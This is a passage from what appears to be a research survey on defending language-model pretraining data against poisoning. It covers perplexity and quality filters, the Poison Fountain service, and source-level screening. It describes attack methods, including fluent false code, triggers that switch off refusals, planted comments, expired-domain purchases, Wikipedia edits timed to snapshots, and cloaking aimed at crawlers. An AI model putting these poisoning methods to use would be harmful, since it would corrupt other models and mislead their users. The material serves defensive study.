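Such a sample is important because a low average false-alarm rate can hide heavy losses in one kind of text. If software manuals make up one page in a thousand, a filter could delete every one of them and still have a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%.

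### What pruning does to a model

If nobody checks the individual deletions, the filter has to be justified by its effect on models trained on the remaining text. Most of the evidence about this effect comes from quality filtering, which removes far more text than filtering for poison would require.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tested which range of perplexity to keep. They scored each corpus with a small model trained on part of it and kept the documents with the lowest, middle or highest scores. Then they trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the selected text and tested them on 33 tasks.

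The best choice depended on the corpus. It was the half with the highest perplexity for the Pile, a collection of 22 mostly curated sources, and the middle half for Dolma, which is about four-fifths Common Crawl. The scores below run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

| Corpus and model size | All tasks, no pruning | All tasks, half kept | Symbolic problems, no pruning | Symbolic problems, half kept |
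|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 | 4.40 | 3.30 |

In all four comparisons, pruning raised the average score but lowered the score on symbolic problems, though two of those drops were very small. On the Pile, pruning removed the most predictable half of the data, so a shortage of surprising text cannot explain the drop there.

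The Pile result is a problem for a defender, because a filter that keeps the highest-perplexity documents also keeps any random-token poison. High-perplexity documents are often rich in a curated collection but more often junk in a web crawl. Keeping the middle of the perplexity range is better for both data quality and poison removal, since it removes both random and repetitive text.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a corpus of European Portuguese, gives some support for removing both the least and the most predictable text. The corpus developers measured how well several language models predicted the documents each filter had removed. Documents that failed the Gopher and FineWeb quality rules were harder to predict than those that passed every filter, while documents removed for repetition were the easiest of all. The developers sampled the documents that broke each rule most severely,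 which exaggerates the contrast. They take the first result as confirmation that the rules remove low-quality text, but a good table or a page in dialect can also be hard to predict.

Training experiments are better evidence. *FineWeb2* compared ways of adapting three groups of filters to nine languages, training 207 models in all. The chosen versions removed between 26% and 47% of the data on average. For each group, the models trained without those filters had the worst average rank.

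### When data runs short

Deleting half a corpus is practical only if enough text remains. Otherwise the developer has to train on the same pages repeatedly, and each repetition teaches the model less. Ankner and colleagues found that pruning still helped when the model went through the pruned text four times, but not beyond that.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The stop-word rule alone left 50.4% of the tokens, RefinedWeb's rules left 13%, and the full DCLM-baseline pipeline left 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on each version for as long as it helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the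 unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss on three collections of cleaner text.

They also added junk to the sample. Documents made of random strings of letters hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Adding real documents with their words in random order helped a model with 330 million parameters, at least when the junk was no more than a few times the size of the original sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the shuffled documents still carry information about which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

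However, the sample was tiny. RefinedWeb's rules reduced it to about 87 million tokens, far too few for a billion-parameter model, so the filtered versions were at a severe disadvantage. For a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb's selection at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computation limits training.

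*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more moderate conclusion. When the number of repetitions was the same, filtered text gave better results. But one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the text selected by DCLM-baseline, and the researchers think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both. Repetition also did more harm to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They began to get worse at four repetitions, compared with eight for ordinary models. Since many recent large models have this design, strict filtering may now do more harm than older experiments suggest.

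*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, in experiments on German text, several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. The gains continued even after seven passes. This is compatible with Jha and colleagues' result, because seven repetitions are far fewer than 32. A filter that leaves a quarter of the data may well be worth the repetition it causes, but one that leaves a fortieth may not be.

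Researchers also disagree partly because they measure different things. Ankner and colleagues found that pruning improved task scores but made the models worse at predicting text from the original corpus. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss. They summarise *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) as finding that quality classifiers may improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

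These experiments would not reveal a backdoor, so they don't justify keeping random text that comes with a trigger. A shortage of data isn't a strong objection to a narrow poison filter either, because the filters in these experiments delete roughly a quarter of the text or more, while a narrow one might delete only 0.1% of honest pages. Those deletions could be concentrated in certain genres and languages, so a defender should measure the false-alarm rate for each before deleting anything.

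## Poison that reads like ordinary text or code

A randomness filter wrongly deletes legitimate tables and manuals, and it also misses fluent poison. The best-measured example of fluent poison comes from Poison Fountain, the service that generates faulty code and technical prose for crawlers. A language model predicts its text more accurately than ordinary web text, and the published pipelines remove some of it only because of its format.

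### Errors that perplexity misses

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Of these, 968 were text, 1,003 were code and 29 were mixed or unreadable. In a sample of 50 text responses, 41 resembled technical documentation and seven resembled news.

Three researchers then checked 322 of the documents for references to software functions that don't exist, incorrect uses of real ones, false statements of fact and broken logic. At least two of them found a defect in 219 documents (68.0%). The rate was similar for code (66.5%) and text (69.6%). Broken logic appeared in more than half of the documents of each type, and 41.8% of the text documents contained a false statement of fact.

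The defects are easy to overlook. One news item reports a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. A piece of documentation recommends a feature for Python 3.20, which doesn't exist either. A code sample writes an empty entry if a value is present and tries to write the value if it isn't, although every function in the sample is real and the syntax is correct.

Poison Fountain's text documents had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. Any upper cutoff that keeps at least half of FineWeb therefore also keeps more than half of Poison Fountain's text. The poison was also more predictable than FineWeb under two larger scoring models.

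A single error hardly changes a whole document's perplexity. In a document of 500 tokens, replacing a correct word with a false one that is a thousand times less likely would raise perplexity only from 31 to 31.4. Scoring short passages separately would make the error more visible, but unpoisoned text also contains many unlikely words, such as unfamiliar names and exact dates.

Another example comes from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, in which Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in datasets that developers might use for fine-tuning to raise a model's benchmark scores. Measured with GPT-2, the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks: 21 against 25 for exam questions, 59 against 233 for tweets, and 35 against 92 for open-ended questions. A filter for high perplexity, set to allow at most 5% false alarms, caught 2.8%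 of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poison in the other two tasks.

Wu and colleagues point out that filtering out text with unusually low perplexity, rather than high, might help. Among the tweets, a randomly chosen poisoned example had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. But a defender would have to know beforehand that the poison was unusually predictable. On the open web, removing predictable text would also delete a lot of plain, well-edited writing, and Poison Fountain's median perplexity is much closer to that of honest text.

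### What the pipelines remove

Poison Fountain's code passes the published filters almost as often as real code does. When Zhang and colleagues ran it through the StarCoder2 pipeline, 93.6% survived, compared with 95.0% of raw source files from GitHub. An attacker who needed 250 such files in the training set would have to plant only about 267. Among the documents that annotators read, the share with defects fell only slightly, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

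These figures apply only if the code reaches the pipeline. StarCoder2 takes its files from public repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers, so someone would first have to upload the code to a repository. The ten archived code documents that the researchers found in Common Crawl also passed, but ten is a small sample.

The share of imitation documentation that survived filtering varied much more, from 0.1% under DCLM-baseline to 13.0% under FineWeb and 50.8% under C4. The Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals, but it also deletes nearly all genuine software documentation. C4 does not have this rule.

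FineWeb kept only 1.6% of the imitation documentation. If documentation makes up 82% of Poison Fountain's text, as the sample of 50 suggests, then about 65% of the other text must have passed to bring the overall rate to 13.0%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that Poison Fountain's news articles pass much more easily than its manuals. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the annotators had read, and 23 of those 27 were defective. That share is higher than before filtering, but with so few documents the increase could be due to chance.

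Little of Poison Fountain's text survives DCLM-baseline, but a pipeline that used only DCLM-baseline's classifier would keep the poison nearly four times as often as ordinary pages. When the researchers applied the classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the cutoff for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average score than FineWeb, probably because text that looks like a manual also looks educational.

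Poison Fountain might just be good at imitating pages that filters favour. To check whether the problem is more general, Zhang and colleagues took poison from three published attacks known to change a model's behaviour. They compared each poisoned example with its clean original, in individual filters and in complete pipelines. The table shows the difference in survival in percentage points, where a negative number means that fewer poisoned examples survived than clean ones.

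| Attack | Pairs tested | Individual filters | Complete pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in film reviews | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Corrupted code completion | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| Trigger that switches off refusals | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

No difference exceeded 6.4 points, and in some cases the poison did better. In the third attack, for example, the poisoned examples replace brief refusals with full answers, which a filter that checks length and form rates as better text.

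The zero for film reviews is weaker evidence than it appears because most entries in that collection are single sentences, and the text pipelines' minimum lengths would probably remove both the poisoned and clean versions. The other two attacks are also designed for fine-tuning data or code, not web pages. Still, none of the filters removed most of the poison while keeping the clean originals.

### Checking the content instead

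If format is a poor guide, a defender could check whether the content is correct. For code, the simplest check is whether the software it refers to exists, but references to missing software are no more common in the poison than in real code. Looking up names could flag one Poison Fountain sample that imports "JSONRPCErrorError", a garbled version of a real name. Overall, though, only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code documents had an import that the researchers' software couldn't find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a public collection of source code. Real projects often import their own private files, which a checker can't look up. A checker can look up everything in Python's standard library, and among documents that used it, 3.4% of the poisoned ones and 3.8% of the real ones referred to something that wasn't there.

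A second idea is to search the training data for known false strings. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that every defect their annotators had confirmed occurred exactly once in the 2,000 documents. Poison Fountain writes a new text for each request, so a search for the Fort Worth Astros sentence would find only the document it came from. The strings that did recur were harmless, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. The researchers also built a detector that flagged any identifier missing from a large table of real ones, but it wrongly flagged 61.5% of the identifiers in genuine code.

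A language model could read each document and look for mistakes. The researchers gave six models the same written criteria as the human annotators and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two judges agree on a share pₒ of the documents and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The best of the six, Kimi-K2, called 59.6% of the documents defective and agreed with the humans on 80%. By chance they would have agreed on about 53.5%, which gives κ = 0.57. The worst model scored 0.16. The three humans had a κ of 0.92 among themselves, on a version of the measure for more than two judges.

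Three of the models came close to the human defect rate but flagged different documents. They were better at detecting false facts and invented functions, which a reader can check in isolation, than broken logic or the misuse of a real function, which a reader may have to follow the whole document to catch.

The published figures imply that Kimi-K2 missed about 46 of the 219 defective documents and flagged about 19 of the 103 that the humans considered sound. At that false-alarm rate of around 18%, it would wrongly flag 180 million of a billion unpoisoned pages. The rate on real web pages might differ, since even the sound documents in this test came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also used small or older models and didn't adjust the prompt to improve agreement, so a stronger judge may well do better. But even a perfect judge of correctness would flag the many pages that contain honest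 mistakes.

Judges can also fail when the poison contains no errors. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuning attack that a model judge couldn't filter out even when they told it exactly how the attack worked.

Anomaly detection looks for examples that are unlike the rest, whether or not they are correct. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested it on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 honest mathematics exercises. The poison was meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed. Furukawa and Oprea ran three detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together, and set each to flag the most unusual 2%.

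In five of these nine tests, the detector found no poison at all. The best result came from a detector that examined only the answers. It found 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A language model that rated each example for quality and safety did much worse. It found 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of what it flagged was poisoned, slightly less than the 1.9% one would expect from choosing examples at random. (The researchers didn't tell it what kind of attack to look for.)

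Checking facts against a reference database has worked better, though only in medicine and only on the answers of already trained models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This method would be harder to apply to training data, where poison is much rarer and most pages cover subjects with no such database.

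### Whether fluent poison works

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so their study can't show whether that output does any harm. Common Crawl's first six archives of 2026 held 14 Poison Fountain documents, too few to have much effect on a model's general ability.

Poison Fountain also lacks a trigger, so clean text can counteract it. For example, true statements about the Danube can weaken the effect of a false one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured this effect in *Layer of Truth* by further training models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

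A minority of false statements therefore had a limited effect, even though the training text contained only statements about these facts. However, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

It may also matter that Poison Fountain never repeats an error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability of that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

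When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for correct solutions. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. For models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the figure was about 5 points above 50% when the errors were unpredictable, but about 7 points below 50% when the model could learn which error to expect.

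By this reasoning, the feature that defeats a search for known strings also makes Poison Fountain's individual errors harder to learn. A model is unlikely to remember a baseball team that appears only once. But the errors could follow a pattern. If the generator often reverses the two branches of a condition, a model might learn to make that error without seeing the same code twice. Nobody has tested this, and results from arithmetic in a small model are only a rough guide to how a large model learns code and prose.

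Poison that repeats a claim has a clearer effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on web text with a small amount of planted opinion. The opinions favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They checked how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the planted choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

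The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. "Tuned" models had also gone through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of good answers) with data that contained no poison.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | Tuned model, 0.001% poison | Tuned model, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
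| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference shifted by about 19 points in the largest base model and by a similar amount in the others. At 0.001%, the effect grew with model size. One likely reason is that each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more poisoned tokens at the same percentage. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model trained on a similar number at 0.001% and shifted by 11.1. But the number of poisoned tokens doesn't fully explain the size of the shift. At 0.01%, the 150-million-parameter model trained on about 600,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16.0 points, whereas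 the largest model trained on 520,000 at 0.001% and shifted by only 11.2.

If each planted text is about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each of the 40 texts roughly 260 times at the lowest poisoning rate and 26,000 times at the highest. The researchers mixed the poison directly into the training data, so the copies never went through deduplication. To get past deduplication, a real campaign would need many different wordings of the same claim, and the experiment doesn't show how well those would work.

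Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining effect was about the same size when the training data contained a hundredth as much poison. A difference of two or three points is hard to interpret when the test has only 20 questions for each pair of rivals.

The results in the table come from poison laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could recognise fairly easily. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels and left plain prose, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points. After tuning, its shift was −0.3 points, so no effect remained, but the smallest model kept a shift of 9.0 points. In this experiment, the form of poison that was hardest to filter was also the one that tuning removed most completely from the larger models.

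Brand preferences may be easier to remove than facts. In the medical study described in the clinical review, planted misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the poison.

Changing a model's answer doesn't necessarily change what it does with the information. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight existing models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 false statements for each altered fact. They trained matching copies on true statements. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used a fixed rule to choose one of eight cities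 from the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often for the poisoned models than for the copies trained on true statements.

But the poison also led to other wrong answers. One model, Gemma-2-9B, chose the false capital 10.3 points more often, while its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. The rule can choose a third city when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

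Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers briefly trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model further on data in which either the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text made up 1.76% of the tokens.

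They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on the corrected posts and one for those trained on neutral text. Most of these answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. This training was much more concentrated than a few posts in a corpus of trillions of tokens. But some models repeated the story of the arrests after they had stopped giving the false number, so a developer who tested only for the number would have missed the story.

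## Screening whole sources

Even when a false page reads like a true one, a filter may be able to identify it by the website it came from. Source-level screening accepts or rejects all pages from a domain together. This can work well against a domain that serves only poison, but poison can also come from websites that are otherwise reliable.

### Lists and scores

The simplest method is a blocklist. The pipeline in *FLUX* rejects a page if its registered domain appears in any category of the UT1 blocklist, which removed 0.26% of the data. Three more filters then search the web address for banned words. The first rejects a page if a banned word stands on its own in the address, the second if a banned string occurs anywhere, even inside a longer word, and the third only if two milder words occur together. *Olmo 3* reports that a similar step, using the banned words from FineWeb and RefinedWeb,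 removed about 1% of its pool.

Looking up a domain in a blocklist takes almost no compute, but it works only if somebody has already listed the domain. The people who compile these lists mostly look for pornography, malware and similar content, so a new tarpit won't be on them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for public disclosures of poison addresses, a signal that doesn't depend on how the text reads. Compiling a blocklist this way takes some work, since only eight of the 173 candidate addresses they collected qualified as disclosed sources of generated text. Blocking those eight would have removed only 11.5% of the generated documents that the researchers found in Common Crawl, because the rest came from the iocaine developer's two undisclosed sites. One of the eight served ordinary blog pages, so a defender should check some archived pages before blocking a domain.

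An allowlist keeps only approved sources, which stops poison from unknown domains but also discards most of the web. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, so a corpus of that size would need about 1,500 approved sources as large as Wikipedia.

Reputation and provenance scores fall between the two. A reputation score might combine a domain's age, its changes of ownership and how its pages fared in earlier filtering. A provenance score would also take into account who can write on a page and when each part of the text appeared. A pipeline can use such scores to take fewer pages from doubtful domains without banning them. It is hard to choose what the scores should reward. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, conclude that for a general web crawl "any notion of which domains to trust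 is ad-hoc at best."

### Pooling pages from one domain

A defender can also judge a domain by testing a sample of its pages. Suppose a test flags 60% of poison pages and 5% of honest ones. That is a poor test for single pages, since it misses two poison pages in five and flags one honest page in 20. But 20 pages from a wholly poisoned domain should produce about 12 flags, and 20 pages from an honest domain about one. If the test flags each page with probability q, the probability of at least six flags is

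P = Σ C(20, j) qʲ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ʲ

where the sum runs from j = 6 to 20 and C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j pages from 20. For q = 0.6 this gives 99.8%, and for q = 0.05 it gives 0.033%. A rule of "six or more of 20" therefore catches almost every poisoned domain and rejects about three honest domains in 10,000.

Because poisoned domains are so rare, even this rule may reject too many honest ones. If one domain in 100,000 is poisoned, then out of a million domains the rule rejects all ten poisoned ones and about 330 honest ones. Requiring eight flags would still catch 98% of the poisoned domains and reject only about three honest domains in a million.

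The calculation assumes that every page on a bad domain is poison. If only some are, the test flags fewer pages and the rule soon stops working.

| Share of the domain's pages that are poison | Chance that the test flags a random page | Chance of six or more flags in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 67% |
| 100% | 60% | 99.8% |

The calculation also treats errors on different pages as independent, but they probably aren't, because pages on one site share a subject, style and template. Suppose that 1% of honest sites are full of tables, and that the test flags 60% of their pages and slightly under 5% of pages elsewhere, keeping the overall average at 5%. The rule would reject nearly all of those sites, or about 1% of all honest domains, which is 30 times the calculated rate.

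*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured the benefit of pooling page scores on real sites, although it was looking for websites written by language models, not poison. The test set included 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before such models were common, and 1,172 copies of sites in which a language model had written new main text for every page. The study scored each page with an existing detector and gave each site's distribution of scores to a simple classifier. With one page per site, the classifier missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12%.

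Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. Independent errors would have kept shrinking as more pages were tested, so the remaining ones probably come from features of whole sites. One misclassified site hosted the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models predict its text very well. Another was a shop whose pages all carried the same kind of disclaimer. Testing more pages from these sites wouldn't help.

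Many sites are also too small to test. He and Govindan required 15 pages with enough English prose, and only 117,069 of about 1.3 million sampled sites had that many. Poison Fountain's own feed had 14 documents in Common Crawl, so it would also have been too small.

The number of pages per source depends on what counts as a source. He and Govindan counted every full domain name, including each subdomain, as a separate site. *FLUX* groups subdomains under their registered domain. Grouping is unfair to bloggers on a platform where thousands of unrelated people each have a subdomain, because one bad blog could get them all removed. But if subdomains are separated, a maze's operator can spread its pages over so many of them that none has enough pages to test. A defender could pool pages by subdomain on known hosting platforms and by registered domain everywhere else.

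Pooling might also make a weak test of content useful. The best language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues tried flagged about 60% of Poison Fountain's documents and about 18% of the sound ones. If the same rates applied to poisoned and honest domains, rejecting every domain with nine or more flags in 20 documents would catch 94% of the poisoned domains and about one honest domain in 200. That error rate is too high for automatic removal, but the rule could produce a shortlist for people to review. Nobody has tested this, and mistakes on honest sites are probably clustered too, since a careless writer makes them on many pages.

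### Comments and advertisements on honest sites

An attacker who doesn't own a domain can still plant text on websites that let strangers post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, estimates how often a planted comment would reach a training set, using an analysis called HalfLife. The analysis multiplies the probabilities that a page in the crawl has a comment section, that text extraction keeps the comment, and that the page then survives filtering.

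To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They didn't post anything on real websites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with biased questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rules about form, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, for a combined rate of 5.5%. The estimate is therefore

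0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of all pages in the crawl. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. Because a crawl contains many more pages than the corpus made from it, the number of affected documents would be more than twice Wikipedia's.

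By the formula n/p, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, because the 3.4% would no longer apply.

The estimate is probably too high for a casual attacker, because it assumes anyone can post wherever comments appear. In the researchers' count of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Spam protection that isn't visible in the HTML would reduce it further, and a different pipeline might keep more or fewer pages.

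Source screening can do little about this kind of poison. The affected pages are spread across many legitimate sites, and a single comment hardly changes a page's score, let alone a domain's. Blocking those sites would discard too much good text to justify removing the comments.

Advertisements seem to be a much poorer route for poison. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually inside a separate frame whose contents the host page cannot read. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. The researchers studied only slots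 that advertising networks fill automatically, not sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's own server inserts, which a crawler might well collect as ordinary text.

### Trusted sources that change

A domain's reputation is based on its past, but its owner can change. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one could have supplied different images. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and in six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

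A text archive such as Common Crawl is safer in one respect, because it stores the text itself and a domain's new owner can't change old copies. But later crawls may return to the same addresses and collect whatever the new owner puts there. A reputation score should therefore start again when a domain changes hands. Registration records can reveal a change of owner, though not perfectly. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners, but the old owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them.

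Almost any allowlist would include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but training sets use complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied. The false text would then stay in that copy permanently, even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

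Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate how often this would work, without editing any articles themselves. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of articles in the English edition. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often easier to poison because copying them takes less time and the timing varies less. A real attacker would poison far fewer articles, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts, but 250 documents is a tiny fraction of the English edition.

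The researchers proposed two remedies. The first is for the program to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when it will reach a particular one. Detecting vandalism takes about 2.5 hours on average, so roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. The second is for Wikipedia to hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Without Wikipedia's help, a corpus developer could get a similar effect by using only text that appears in two successive copies. None of these measures would stop a subtle falsehood that editors don't notice.

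### Poison that only crawlers receive

Some websites show readers normal pages but serve crawlers different content, a practice called cloaking. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) includes cases where the site replaces the whole page for AI agents. A site that participates in Poison Fountain does something similar when it forwards crawlers' requests to the service. The poison then appears under the address of a site with years of genuine articles and a good reputation, and a person who visits the site to check it sees nothing wrong.

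The most direct test is to request the same page twice, once as a declared crawler and once as an ordinary browser on another network, and compare the main text. A site that serves poison for every crawler request would fail on the first page. If it poisoned only a share s of those requests, n comparisons would find at least one difference with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is 88% for s = 0.1 and n = 20. A defender could therefore check a sample of pages from each domain instead of downloading the whole web twice.

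Honest sites also vary their pages. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* cites research showing that a page can depend on the visitor's region, profile and browser settings, so developers comparing versions of a page should look for unrelated text, not small differences. Disguising a crawler as a reader also raises an ethical problem, because many site owners use these tools to stop AI companies from taking their text, and the disguise gets around that refusal. A developer who finds such a site should drop it rather than train on the version meant for readers.

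Two easier checks don't require a disguise. The first is to request the same address twice, minutes apart. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so the two documents should be unrelated. This wouldn't detect the Nepenthes maze, where each address keeps the same text. The second check is to request an address that shouldn't exist. A legitimate site usually returns an error, but Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's feed returns generated text for any address, even the one where crawlers look for the site's rules. These checks are untested at scale and would work only until the operators changed their software.

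### Comparing copies over time

A defender can also compare a page with an older copy from an earlier crawl. The strictest version uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now publish hashes, so users can discard any image that differs from the original. This stops the attack through expired domains, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others still online had probably just been resized or recompressed.

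Less strict comparisons also flag many domains. Carlini and colleagues compared copies of LAION-400M made about five months apart, using a measure of how similar two images look. Of 5.6 million domains, 4.1 million had at least one changed image. They inspected a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious.

Web text changes even more freely, and there is no trusted original to compare it with. But the main text of an old article should usually stay much the same. If most of the old articles on a domain have turned into unrelated text since the last crawl, the domain may have a new owner or have started serving poison to crawlers. This signal would be more reliable than a change on one page, although it can't help with domains new to the archive.

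For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new user-submitted text has appeared since the previous crawl. Any active discussion would trigger this, so it could only select pages for closer inspection. They also suggest marking pages with comment forms that don't require an account. By their counts, roughly 0.8% of crawled pages have such forms (23% of 3.4%), so even discarding all those pages would remove much less text than most quality filters do. A developer could lose less by giving the marked pages a lower weight in training or by removing only the comments.

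Nobody has tested either suggestion. Changing website software may work better, since WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments. Requiring an account to comment on those pages would block many automated comments before a crawler could collect them.

### What it costs to drop a domain

Dropping a domain loses whatever genuine text the crawler would have received from it. If a site gives crawlers only poison, dropping it loses nothing, because the crawler could not have collected the genuine pages. But dropping a site with 10,000 genuine pages and 20 with planted comments loses 500 genuine pages for each poisoned one.

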